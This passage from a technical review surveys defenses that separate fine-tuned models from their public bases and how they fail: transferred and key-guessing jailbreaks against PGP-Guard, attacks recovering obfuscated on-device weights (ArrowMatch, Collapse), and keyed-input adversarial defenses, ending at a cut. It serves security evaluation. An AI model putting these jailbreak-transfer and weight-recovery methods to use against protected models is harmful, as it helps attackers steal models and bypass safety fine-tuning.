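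*One Leak Away* cites this proof but doesn't mention rotary encoding. Perhaps its code uses the same factor for both entries of a pair, or one factor for a whole head, which would leave attention unchanged. Otherwise, the rescaling would have disturbed the model's attention, so the protected base was already a different model when fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning would then have partly repaired the damage.

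If the transformation damaged the model and fine-tuning repaired it, the repaired model might end up far from the base, which could explain why so many jailbreaks stopped working. The good results on math and code are evidence against severe damage, because Tan and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass through each dataset, at a low learning rate. They could find out by running the jailbreaks on the transformed Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning. If the transformation left the model's function unchanged, 87 percent should still succeed.

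An owner can avoid the problem by rescaling queries and keys in a way that is compatible with rotary encoding. *FPTQuant* (2025), a method for compressing language models, does this with one factor for each pair of dimensions. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that a single factor for a whole head is also safe, and that rotary encoding doesn't restrict the rescaling of values and outputs. In models where several query heads share one key head, such as Llama-3-8B, those query heads must also share their factors. The MLPs in Llama models allow a similar rescaling, which could make up for some of the freedom lost in attention.

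Tan and colleagues tested the permutation and the rescaling only together. Wei and colleagues also tested each one alone, but against merging. On one image task, the merged model's average accuracy was 5.9 percent with only the permutation, 10.9 percent with only the rescaling and 5.0 percent with both. The permutation lowered accuracy more than the rescaling did because merging combines weights by their position in the network. The calculation above predicts that the permutation alone would do nothing against jailbreaks. Testing each part alone against jailbreaks would check that prediction and show how much the rescaling contributes.

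### Attacks from unrelated bases

Tan and colleagues also optimized jailbreaks on one base and tried them on undefended models fine-tuned from another. Attacks usually worked best when optimized on the target's own base, but many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60 percent. Attacks optimized on Llama-2-13B did noticeably worse on models from other bases, averaging about 37 percent.

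Even that average is higher than every rate in the PGP-Guard column, where the highest is 33.8 percent. An attacker with the right base did worse against a protected model than an attacker with the wrong base did, on average, against an unprotected one. This is puzzling if PGP-Guard works by cutting the tie between a model and its base, because cutting it completely should make the base about as useful to the attacker as an unrelated model, not less useful.

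PGP-Guard may have made the models harder to jailbreak in general. That would be welcome, but it would be robustness rather than decoupling, and the method isn't designed to produce it. Alternatively, the protected models may respond less well to long or unusual prompts, a weakness that the math and code syntax tests might not reveal. Or the protection may work only against attacks made on the original base, in which case an attacker could get around it by using a different public model.

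Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. One is to attack the protected models with jailbreaks made on unrelated base models. If these still succeed 60 percent of the time, the defense has little practical use, since the attacker can download another base for free. The other is to optimize jailbreaks directly on the protected models, using their weights. If that works as well as it does on ordinary fine-tuned models, PGP-Guard hasn't made them more robust. *One Leak Away* reports neither test on protected models.

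### Guessing the key

Tan and colleagues tested one attacker who knows the defense but not the secret key. The attacker draws a random key, applies it to the public base, fine-tunes the result and uses it as a surrogate. The team made ten attempts on each of three bases and recorded the highest success rate for each fine-tuning task. These maximum rates averaged about 23 percent for Llama-2-7B, 36 percent for DeepSeek-7B and 31 percent for Qwen-7B, with an overall average of 29.9 percent. The attack on the plain base averaged about 25 percent across the same three models, so the best of ten guesses added less than 5 points.

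This is better evidence than most decoupling defenses offer, because the attacker trained surrogates with the same method as the owner. It also adds to the puzzle, because a copy with the wrong key should start from the same function as the target and train in much the same way. One would therefore expect it to be a fairly good surrogate.

Each attempt took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The test counts only the best of the ten attempts, but a real attacker could send the target all ten prompts for the same request and would need only one to work. If each prompt independently had a 20 percent chance of working, at least one would work 89 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower if the prompts tend to fail on the same requests, but it could still be far above 29.9 percent.

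A more capable attacker would fine-tune surrogates under many random keys and look for a single prompt that works on all of them, instead of trying the surrogates one by one. Such a prompt would have to rely on weaknesses that don't depend on the key, and the target may well share those. If each surrogate took as long as a key-guessing attempt, twenty would take about 240 hours on one processor, which is feasible for a determined attacker. Tan and colleagues didn't try this natural extension of the original attack, which already uses several fine-tuned copies for guidance.

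The PGP-Guard tests also didn't include an attacker who could query the protected model. On undefended models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, queries raised average attack success from 69.6 to 79.4 percent. Queries might help more against PGP-Guard, because the attacker could see from the target's answers which prompts still worked after the unknown transformation. Most chatbots have to answer strangers' questions, so an owner can limit such queries but can rarely prevent them.

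The key also offers no protection once an attacker can read the transformed weights, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reversed the same kind of transformation in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* by comparing the protected weights with the public base.

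## Secretly scrambled weights on a device the attacker can read

PGP-Guard's transformed weights stay on the owner's server. An owner who puts a fine-tuned model on a phone or in a car loses that protection, because whoever holds the device can read its memory. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area whose code and data even the person holding the device can't read. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network in a TEE can make it about 50 times slower. Designers therefore run the heavy arithmetic on the device's ordinary graphics processor (GPU) and only light work in the TEE.

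The attacker in these studies wants a working copy of the model, so researchers usually measure the copy's accuracy on the private model's task. They compare it with a baseline copy, which an attacker makes by fine-tuning the public base on a small amount of data without seeing any private weights. With a perfect defense, the attacker's copy would be no more accurate than the baseline.

### Hiding part of the model

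The simplest design keeps a few parts of the network in the TEE and leaves the rest readable. Zhang and colleagues attacked five published schemes, four of which work this way. Their attacker downloads a public model, copies the readable private weights into it, and keeps the public weights wherever the TEE hides the private ones. The attacker then trains this combined model on the private model's answers, using a number of queries that is less than 1 percent of the size of the private model's training set.

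The table shows the accuracy of the copies, in percent, for a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-100 images.

| What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Everything (the baseline) | 15.4 |
| The last layer | 70.1 |
| The largest 1 percent of the weights | 74.8 |
| The first four layers | 78.0 |
| A random fifth of the layers, with the others rescaled | 79.3 |
| The steps between layers, with all layers scrambled | 78.5 |
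| Nothing | 81.6 |

Hiding part of a model achieves little if the public model supplies a good substitute for that part. Across three networks and four datasets, the stolen copies were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as the baseline, and an unprotected model was also 4.3 times as accurate. In the four schemes that let the owner adjust how much to hide, an average of 82 to 95 percent of the computation had to run inside the TEE to bring the copies' accuracy down to the baseline, which left little for the GPU to speed up.

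### How a GPU can use scrambled weights

ShadowNet, the scheme that scrambles all the layers, belongs to a second family of designs. These designs give the GPU every large weight matrix, but disguised in a way that only the TEE can undo.

A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. Each column of the matrix is a list of numbers w, and the layer outputs x · w for each column. Suppose the TEE secretly doubles the first column and moves it to third place. The GPU then returns x · (2w) as the third output. The TEE halves this number and moves it back to first place. The result is the same as without scrambling, apart from rounding, so the model loses no accuracy.

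For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the GPU performs about 590,000 multiplications per token, while the TEE performs 768 divisions and some reordering. The TEE can also hide the input by adding a random list r to x. It then subtracts r · w, which it or the owner has computed in advance, from the result.

The owner can also mask the weights by adding secret numbers to them. A mask that is random in every position would hide the weights well, but the TEE would have to multiply x by the whole mask to remove its effect, which takes as much computation as the original layer. Practical masks therefore change only a few weights or follow a simple pattern.

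In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of several schemes on a desktop computer with an Intel TEE. TSQP only rescales the weights, ShadowNet also reorders them, and ArrowCloak, the researchers' own scheme, adds a mask. The times are in milliseconds per input for an image model with about 86 million parameters and a language model with 1.5 billion.

| Method | ViT-Base (images) | GPT2-XL (text) |
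|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 6,394 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 4,382 |
| GPU with unscrambled weights | 227 | 4,341 |

Scrambling saves most of the time full protection would take, and the saving grows with model size. The ratios may differ on a phone, which has different hardware.

### Matching scrambled vectors to the base

An attacker can recover the secret order by comparing the scrambled columns with the public base, even though a layer with 768 columns has far too many possible orders to guess. Fine-tuning changes each column's direction only slightly, and reordering and rescaling don't change it at all, so every scrambled column still points almost the same way as its original in the base.

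Three columns of two numbers each are enough to show this. Each column can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, and the angles give the arrows' directions.

| Column | Base | Fine-tuned | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1), 14° | (4.1, 0.9), 12° | second place, × 0.5: (2.05, 0.45), 12° |
| B | (2, 3), 56° | (1.9, 3.1), 58° | third place, × 3: (5.7, 9.3), 58° |
| C | (−3, 2), 146° | (−2.9, 2.1), 144° | first place, × 2: (−5.8, 4.2), 144° |

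The attacker sees three arrows at 144, 12 and 58 degrees and knows that the base has arrows A, B and C at 14, 56 and 146. Each scrambled arrow is about 2 degrees from its original and more than 40 from any other, so the order must be C, A, B. Dividing the arrows' lengths by those of their originals gives estimated factors of 1.99, 0.51 and 3.03, close to the true 2, 0.5 and 3.

Real columns are even easier to tell apart, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned columns with base columns in three models. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to the correct column was 0.0006, or an angle of about 2 degrees. The distance to the nearest wrong column was 0.80, or about 78 degrees.

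Their attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each scrambled column with the base column closest in direction and adjusts its length to fit. It then trains the resulting copy on labelled data less than 1 percent the size of the original training set. The team tested the attack on five scrambling schemes, using BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and an image model. ArrowMatch put more than 99 percent of the columns back in the correct place, and the copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 1.70 times for a model with no protection. It worked about as well on models fine-tuned with LoRA.

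One of the five schemes, TSQP, tries to remove the resemblance by training the private model to have weights unlike the base's. It did slightly better than the others, but the copies were still 1.64 times as accurate as the baseline. Wang and colleagues explain that the owner can't emphasize this goal much during training without making the model less accurate. The neuron-distance defense faces a similar tradeoff, although it measures distance in activations rather than weights.

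### Turning the columns before release

ArrowCloak, the repair that Wang and colleagues propose, changes the direction of each column. It picks a secret vector v for each layer and replaces every column w with

p × w + q × v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. It then shuffles the columns. The GPU returns p × (x · w) + q × (x · v). The TEE computes x · v once, uses it to remove the second term from every output, and divides by p. In the speed tests, this took 42 to 50 percent longer than using unscrambled weights.

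The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of copies made with ArrowMatch. The third column is for TransLinkGuard, a scheme that only reorders.

| Model and task | Baseline | Reordering only | ArrowCloak | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 44.1 | 89.9 | 55.2 | 92.8 |
| BERT, film reviews | 55.3 | 91.7 | 73.5 | 91.9 |
| GPT-2, question answering | 46.7 | 85.4 | 52.3 | 86.7 |
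| GPT2-XL, film reviews | 67.0 | 95.0 | 60.2 | 95.0 |

ArrowCloak stopped most of the theft, but these attackers didn't adapt to it. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built an attack on ArrowCloak that exploits the v shared by all the columns in a layer. The mask pushes the columns along one line, and singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the line along which they vary most. In the three models the team examined in detail, the estimated line was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true direction of v.

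The attacker then ignores that direction in both the scrambled columns and the base model's columns. The remaining 767 of the 768 dimensions are enough to match the columns as before. After matching them, the attacker can use a simple fit to find p and the amount of mask to subtract.

Across six combinations of model and task, the attack put at least 99.92 percent of the columns in their correct places. The recovered BERT model gave the same answer as the original on 99.5 percent of test inputs, and the recovered image classifier did so on 94.4 percent. On BERT, the attack took under 12 seconds. Unlike ArrowMatch, it needed no queries or training data.

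Wang and colleagues had also argued that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a well-studied problem in cryptography that involves solving equations containing random noise. Proving this requires showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument only rewrites ArrowCloak's equations to look like LWE, which is the wrong direction for such a proof. They found other faults too, including that ArrowCloak's "noise" depends on the other quantities, whereas LWE requires it to be independent of them.

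An owner could use many secret vectors per layer instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT. With 64 vectors, the recovered model still agreed with the original on 95.5 percent of inputs. Agreement fell to 74.4 percent with 256 vectors and 48.1 percent with 512, no better than guessing on a task with two answers. But the TEE has to undo the effect of every vector. With 512, the number needed for real protection, this takes as much arithmetic as running all the protected layers inside the TEE, so there is no longer any reason to use the GPU.

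The attack only works with the right base. When the team matched a scrambled GPT-2 model against a model with the same design but independent pretraining, they placed only 0.09 percent of the columns correctly, and the recovered model was 51.8 percent accurate. Keeping the name of the base secret wouldn't help much, because the attacker can try several public models and see which one gives clear matches. Renofeation should resist this attack even though it copies the base's features, because its model starts from random weights and so has no public original to match. Nobody appears to have tested this.

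### Mixing the columns together

Releasing mixtures of columns disguises the weights better, because no scrambled column then corresponds to a single column of the base. GroupCover, an earlier scheme, mixes columns within groups. Wang and colleagues classify it as protecting directions but left it out of their attack tests because undoing the mixture requires much more work in the TEE.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, looked for a cheaper way. They first showed that the weight transformations in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

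(W + S + L) D Π

W is the private weight matrix, S is a mask that changes only a few entries, and L is a mask built from a few secret vectors, as in ArrowCloak. D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. None of these steps combines different columns of W.

They then designed a single attack, Collapse, for the whole family. Owners often change the secret regularly so that an attacker can't gather evidence about it, but each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. Collapse compares four versions to separate the weights from the changing mask L. It then matches columns to the base, finds the few entries that S altered, and fine-tunes the result on a little labelled data.

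On four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the copies averaged 90 to 91 percent accuracy against every scheme tested, compared with 91.1 percent for unprotected weights and 62.5 percent for the baseline. LoRO, which uses only the mask L, was one of the broken schemes. Xiong and colleagues (2025) had reported in *LoRO* that it reduced the copies' accuracy to 0.94 times the baseline's while making the model only 1.49 times slower.

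Zhou and colleagues' repair releases columns that each combine two of the originals, and it mixes the rows similarly. Each mixture involves so few columns that the TEE can undo it with little computation. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923. Against Collapse, the copies averaged 62.2 percent accuracy, which matches the baseline. Individual results varied, and one copy of a small Qwen model reached 66.9 percent on film reviews, where the baseline was 51.2.

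Zhou and colleagues tested the repair only against the original version of Collapse, which assumes that columns stay separate, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. Mixing only the columns would probably not be enough. A layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 possible pairs, so an attacker could check which pair of base columns best matches each scrambled one. Mixing the rows blocks this simple search, but an attacker who knows the method may find a better one, since ArrowCloak also looked safe until someone designed an attack for it.

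Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM*, describe existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure. Better hardware could remove this trade-off. Some recent Nvidia server chips extend the sealed area to the GPU, but Liu and colleagues note that much hardware in use today lacks this feature.

### Keeping private weights off the GPU

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *No Privacy Left Outside*, avoids matching by putting only public weights on the GPU. The owner leaves a public base unchanged and uses the private data to train small added networks, called slices, that connect nearby layers of the base. The owner then removes the least important slices until accuracy begins to drop. The GPU runs the base's large layers, and the TEE runs the slices and the simple steps between layers.

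The TEE did about 5 percent of the computation on average, and the model ran 6 to 47 times faster than it would have entirely inside the TEE. Copies were 1.23 times as accurate as the baseline on average, and in a larger test Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the copies and the baseline. The protected models lost about 0.3 percent of their accuracy on average. The largest loss was on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.9 to 76.8 percent.

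The results cover image classifiers that are small by current standards, and the owner has to plan the split before training. Still, there is the clearest reason to expect TEESlice to resist matching, because it doesn't rely on a disguise that a better calculation might undo.

### Scrambling a model that anyone can run

The defense against model merging by Wei and colleagues, which PGP-Guard adapts, needs no secure hardware. The owner can publish the protected weights, and anyone can run the model without knowing the secret. Merging is common, and Wei and colleagues counted nearly 30,000 merged models on the sharing site Hugging Face. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that the defense has to change all the weights, so it can't protect an owner who publishes only a LoRA adapter.

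The public base weakens this secret in the same way, and the attacker doesn't need to recover it exactly. Suppose the owner doubled one column of the query weights and halved the matching column of the key weights, and the attacker compares lengths with the base and estimates the factor as 2.02 instead of 2. The attacker divides the query column by 2.02 and multiplies the key column by 2.02. These changes also cancel, so the model computes exactly what it did before, and both columns are within about 1 percent of their original lengths. That should be close enough for merging. Guo and colleagues, who reversed such transformations, also count an attack as successful if the recovered model merges well, even if its weights aren't exactly the originals.

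### Copying and adversarial inputs

Scrambling doesn't make a model harder to fool, because the TEE restores the original outputs. An adversarial example crafted on the base works as well on the scrambled model as on an unscrambled one. (A secret transformation of the inputs is different, because it can change the model's answers.) Wei and colleagues' published models are even easier targets, because anyone can calculate their gradients.

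If scrambling succeeds, an attacker with the device is in the same position as one attacking a model on a private server. They can still use the public base as a surrogate and send inputs to the model on the device. Zhang and colleagues found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked returned only the predicted label. This withholds the confidence scores that some query attacks use, but it doesn't stop transfer attacks.

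If the scrambling fails, the attacker no longer needs to transfer attacks from the public base. A recovered model that agrees with the original on 99.5 percent of inputs should have almost the same gradients, so the attacker can craft adversarial examples on it directly. Decoupling then helps little, as with any attacker who can read the weights. Only general robustness helps, although the attacker would also get a robust model.

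A defense can protect a model well against copying and still leave it closely tied to its public base. TEESlice runs the base's layers with their weights unchanged, so attacks that disturb the base's features may transfer well to the protected model. The slices alter the inputs to later layers, which could weaken such attacks, but the main tests measured theft of the model and of information about its training data, not attack transfer.

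Even the baseline copy may help an attacker fool the model. It is fine-tuned from the same base for the same task, which is what an attacker training a surrogate tries to build. A copy with 60 percent accuracy may be worthless as a product, but it could still share enough of the target's weaknesses that adversarial examples made on the copy also work on the target.

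## Secret keys, adaptive attackers and the charge of obscurity

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if opponents know everything about it except the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the only secret is a random value that the owner can replace if it leaks. A system that is safe only while opponents don't know its design relies on what cryptographers call security through obscurity. Designs are hard to hide for long, and if one leaks, the owner has to replace it.

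*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) adopts a version of this rule for neural networks. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it from the model or its training data.

A random key, such as PGP-Guard's scaling factors, can satisfy this rule, but the key also has to affect the attack, and PGP-Guard's shuffling of hidden units doesn't. Renofeation's random starting weights are impossible to guess, but nobody has tested whether different starting weights lead to different weaknesses.

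The choice of base is a much weaker secret, because an attacker can try the plausible public models and the owner can't switch to another base without retraining. A secret training recipe is plain obscurity, because it protects the model only until someone publishes or guesses it. Private training data is harder to classify. It can hinder an attacker, but the owner didn't choose it at random, usually can't replace it and can't calculate how much protection it gives.

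### Scrambling images with a key

The defenses that have used a key this way the longest scramble a classifier's inputs. The owner picks a secret rearrangement of the pixels, trains the classifier on rearranged images, and applies the same rearrangement to every image a user sends. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can't reproduce the classifier's outputs on another computer.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, introduced the idea and tested it on 784-pixel grayscale images, whose pixels they shuffled completely. On handwritten digits, attacks that caused 92 to 100 percent error on an ordinary classifier caused only 9 to 18 percent on the keyed one. Error on unattacked digits rose from 1 percent to at most 3 percent. On pictures of clothing, error without an attack rose from about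 8 to 11 percent, and the attacks caused 12 to 28 percent error on the keyed classifier.

Shuffling a whole image destroys the shapes in it, which matters more for photographs. When AprilPyone and Kiya tried this, accuracy was only 65 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on ImageNet. They therefore shuffled numbers only within small blocks. A 4×4 block of a color image contains 48 numbers, three color values for each of its 16 pixels. The key sets one random order for these numbers, which is the same in every block. The blocks themselves stay in place, so the image keeps its overall layout.

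This version lowered clean accuracy from 95.5 to 91.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 73.7 to 72.4 percent on ImageNet. AprilPyone and Kiya attacked it using the classifier's own weights but a wrong key, changing each pixel by up to 0.03. The attack fooled the classifier on 3.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images it had first labelled correctly, and on 5.7 percent of those from ImageNet. Attacks made on a separate copy, trained with a guessed key, fooled the classifier 5.1 percent of the time on CIFAR-10.

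They also tried to find the key by starting from a random order and swapping two positions whenever the swap improved the classifier's accuracy. An attack using the key they found this way fooled the classifier on only 3.7 percent of images. The same approach succeeded 78 percent of the time against another version of the defense, which inverts half the numbers in each block instead of shuffling them.

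### Keyed versions of a pretrained model

*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) applied block shuffling to a fine-tuned model with a public base. The base was a pretrained vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together, and it was fine-tuned on scrambled ImageNet photographs. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 0.016. The undefended model was 85.1 percent accurate on clean images and zero percent accurate under attack. The table shows the accuracy of the keyed models in percent.

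| Weights trained | Block size | Ordinary images | Attacks made on the base | Attacks made on a copy with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4×4 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| All | 8×8 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| All | 16×16 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| LoRA | 4×4 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| LoRA | 8×8 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 7.6 |
| LoRA | 16×16 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 0.7 |

This is one of the best results for any decoupling method against an attacker who has only the base, with little loss of clean accuracy and hardly any damage from the attacks. Training every weight took 15 hours on four graphics processors. LoRA took 20 hours on one, but it gave almost no protection with larger blocks once the attacker trained a copy. MaungMaung and colleagues would have missed this weakness if they had tested only attacks made on the base, which the LoRA models resisted as well as the others did.

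They suspect that LoRA's small changes to the first layer can't fully capture the scrambling. A rough calculation supports this. Undoing a random shuffle of the 768 numbers in a 16×16 block would usually require changing the layer in about 760 independent directions, but their LoRA setting allowed only 16. The models may have learned to recognize scrambled images in a way that depends little on the key. If so, a copy with the wrong key would share most of their weaknesses.

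### Why the number of keys misleads

The 48 numbers in a 4×4 block have 48! possible orders, or about 10⁶¹, far too many to try. But the attacker can succeed without finding the right order, by using a perturbation that works under most orders.

Shuffling leaves some perturbations unchanged. If the attacker raises all 48 numbers in a block by the same amount, the change is the same in any order. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 such blocks, so the attacker can choose 64 brightness changes that pass through the scrambling intact, whatever the key. This attack is much more limited than an ordinary one, which can change 3,072 numbers separately, but adding more keys does nothing to stop it.

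In the LoRA results, protection fell as the number of keys rose. The values in a 16×16 block can be ordered in 768! ways, a number with nearly 1,900 digits, but accuracy under the guessed-key attack was 0.7 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for 4×4 blocks. AprilPyone and Kiya's inverting method shows the same pattern. With 2×2 blocks, it has 924 keys, and an attack using the weights and a wrong key succeeded on 9.6 percent of images. With 16×16 blocks, the number of keys has 230 digits, and the attack succeeded on 99 percent.

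The attacker can also succeed more often by preparing for several keys at once. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) froze most of a public network called ConvMixer and retrained only its first layer and classifier, once for each of five keys. The defense picks one of the five at random for each image. Attacks designed on one copy with a guessed key fooled the defense on 8.5 percent of images, and attacks designed on five such copies fooled it on 14.8 percent. The team didn't report results for 50 copies. The defended network classified about 72 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 80 percent for the original.

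The best surrogate is hard to predict. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models*, Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) attacked keyed ConvMixer models on CIFAR-10, counting only images that both surrogate and target had classified correctly before the attack. With 16×16 blocks, their most successful attack fooled the target on 71 percent of these images when made on an unkeyed network and 95 percent when made on a copy with a different key. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022) found the reverse for ResNet-18 with 4×4 blocks. Attacks succeeded 99 percent of the time when made on the unkeyed network and 26 percent when made on the copy with a different key.

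Both studies enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels per side before scrambling them. A 4×4 block then covers less than one original pixel, so most of its values within each color are nearly equal, and shuffling them changes little. This probably explains part of the 99 percent rate, since the rate fell to 56 percent with 16×16 blocks.

### Matching the first layer to the key

An owner who starts from a pretrained vision transformer could avoid any loss of accuracy by reordering the weights in its first layer to match the scrambling. The first layer multiplies the numbers in each patch by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a patch has only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1, and the weights are 1, 3 and 4. The output is 2 + 15 + 4 = 21. If the key reorders the patch to 5, 1, 2 and the owner reorders the weights to 3, 4, 1, the output is 15 + 4 + 2, which is still 21. The later layers then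 receive the same input as they would without the key.

*Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* (Kiya, Iijima and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works for both shuffling and inverting when each block is the same size as a patch. It should also work for smaller blocks that fit inside a patch, because the scrambling still only reorders the patch's numbers. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (2022) does the same for ConvMixer.

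Kiya and colleagues wanted to let a company classify scrambled images without seeing the originals. Their method is ideal for this because the model loses no accuracy and the owner can change the key without retraining. But it provides no defense against adversarial examples. The attacker submits an ordinary-looking image, the owner scrambles it, and the matched first layer cancels the scrambling, so every attack that works on the base also works on the keyed model.

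Fine-tuning afterwards doesn't fix this. *Domain Adaptation for Efficiently Fine-tuning Vision Transformer with Encrypted Images* (2023) matches the first layer to the key and then fine-tunes on scrambled images. As with PGP-Guard's shuffled hidden units, the result should be the model that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced, with the first layer reordered.

MaungMaung and colleagues didn't match the first layer to the shuffle in advance, so their model had to learn to handle it. If it had learned to undo the shuffle perfectly, it could have ended up close to the base model, with the same weaknesses. Any protection therefore depends on training finding a different solution that is almost as accurate, which apparently happened when they trained all the weights.

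### Attackers with the weights or with queries

Taran and colleagues warned that an attacker who could see the scrambled images could easily discover the key, or could train a substitute for the secret step. They expected hiding the network's internal values to prevent this.

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) found a way to train the substitute without any scrambled images. Their attacker has the classifier's weights but not the key, as AprilPyone and Kiya had also assumed. The attacker places a new trainable network in front of the classifier, freezes the classifier's weights, and trains the new network on ordinary labelled images until the combination classifies them correctly. The combination needs no key, so the attacker can compute its gradients and use them to craft adversarial examples.

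These examples reduced the accuracy of a block-shuffling classifier on CIFAR-10 from 97 percent to zero, and Rusu and colleagues did not need to recover the secret order to make them. If the classifier was fine-tuned from a public base, an attacker might also be able to recover the order by comparing its first layer with the base's, much as others have unscrambled weights stored on a device.

Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed defense. For each image, it trains a tiny network to reproduce the pixels, starting from secret random weights, and passes that network's internal activations to the classifier. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.1 percent. Accuracy fell to 75.6 percent under attacks made on ten copies of the defense with guessed keys, to 39.2 percent under attacks made on one ordinary network with adversarial training, and to 35.3 percent under the substitute attack. Testing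 only with guessed keys would therefore have greatly overstated the protection. Transforming one small image with this defense takes as much computation as running a large classifier.

An attacker who can send queries doesn't need the key or the weights, because the owner's system applies the key to every query. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on scrambled CIFAR-10 images. The model kept about 94 percent accuracy against gradient attacks made without the key, but only 0.4 percent against an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image according to the model's scores.

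Their solution is to train four models with different keys and average the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random for each query. Accuracy under the query attack rose to 76.5 percent, and clean accuracy was 98.2 percent. Averaging all four every time gave only 1.5 percent under the same attack, so the protection came from the randomness rather than from having more keys. With four models, there are only five possible combinations of three or four, so an attacker could remove much of the randomness by sending each image several times and averaging the scores. This would take more queries, and the standard attack in their test doesn't do it.

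### The record of retested defenses

Keyed inputs are one example of a pattern that researchers have documented since at least *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). In that paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested defenses that had seemed strong and found that many only made the gradient hard to compute. When the researchers approximated the step that obstructed the gradient, or averaged over its randomness, the defenses gave much less protection than their designers had reported, and sometimes none.

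Designers then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke a newer group of defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), including some that had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most of the language model defenses tested also failed against attacks built for them. These failures are a good reason to give little weight to a designer's first results, though they don't prove that a new defense will fail.

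Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defense, and that if it doesn't, it is probably badly designed. Several of the keyed-input results don't show this advantage. In the vision transformers with all weights trained, guessed-key attacks did slightly less damage than attacks made on the untouched base. When AprilPyone and Kiya combined gradients from 30 keys, their attack fooled the model on 1.7 percent of images, fewer than with a single wrong key. These models may be safer than most, but it is at least as likely that nobody has attacked them well.

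Companies have also started to use adaptive testing in practice. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's Gemini models, notes that many academic tests still use attacks that don't adapt. To avoid relying on obscurity, its team adapted attacks to each defense.

### How capable are real attackers?

Some researchers think these standards are too strict for practical use. A real attacker may not know which defense a company uses, may lack the skill to design a new attack, and may get only a few queries before the company blocks the account. PubDef is based on similar reasoning and assumes an attacker who only runs known algorithms on public models.

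*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) makes this argument for a defense that alters a classifier's output scores to mislead query attacks. It argues that adaptive attacks take a lot of work to design and that an attacker would use up queries discovering the defense. With 100 queries per image, the classifier kept 81.4 percent accuracy against ordinary query attacks and 57.3 percent against an attacker who knew to search in the opposite direction. A revised version, which raises and lowers the scores in waves, kept 78.3 and 76.4 percent against the same two attacks.

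The argument has some force. Suppose a defense raises the number of queries per successful attack from 1,000 to 50,000, and the company allows 1,000 a day. An attack that took one day now takes 50, which gives the company much more time to notice it. Hiding the base or the recipe can also add to the attacker's work, and it takes almost no effort. The company has no reason to announce either, as long as the model would still be acceptably safe if both became known.

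The weakness of the argument is that attackers share their work. One skilled person can design an adaptive attack and publish the code, and everyone else only has to run it. A limit of 100 queries also does little if the attacker can open 100 accounts, and thousands of people can use the same jailbreak prompt. Making attacks harder helps most when attackers have to develop each one from scratch. Giving every device its own key, as Taran and colleagues propose for self-driving cars, could help because an attack on one car might then fail on the next. An owner would have to check this, since in the LoRA results attacks made under one key worked almost perfectly under another.

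"Real attackers won't do this" is a prediction about people, and a test on a model can't confirm it. People who make the practical argument should therefore say how much their defense increases the queries, computing time or money an attacker needs.

### What a fair test would include

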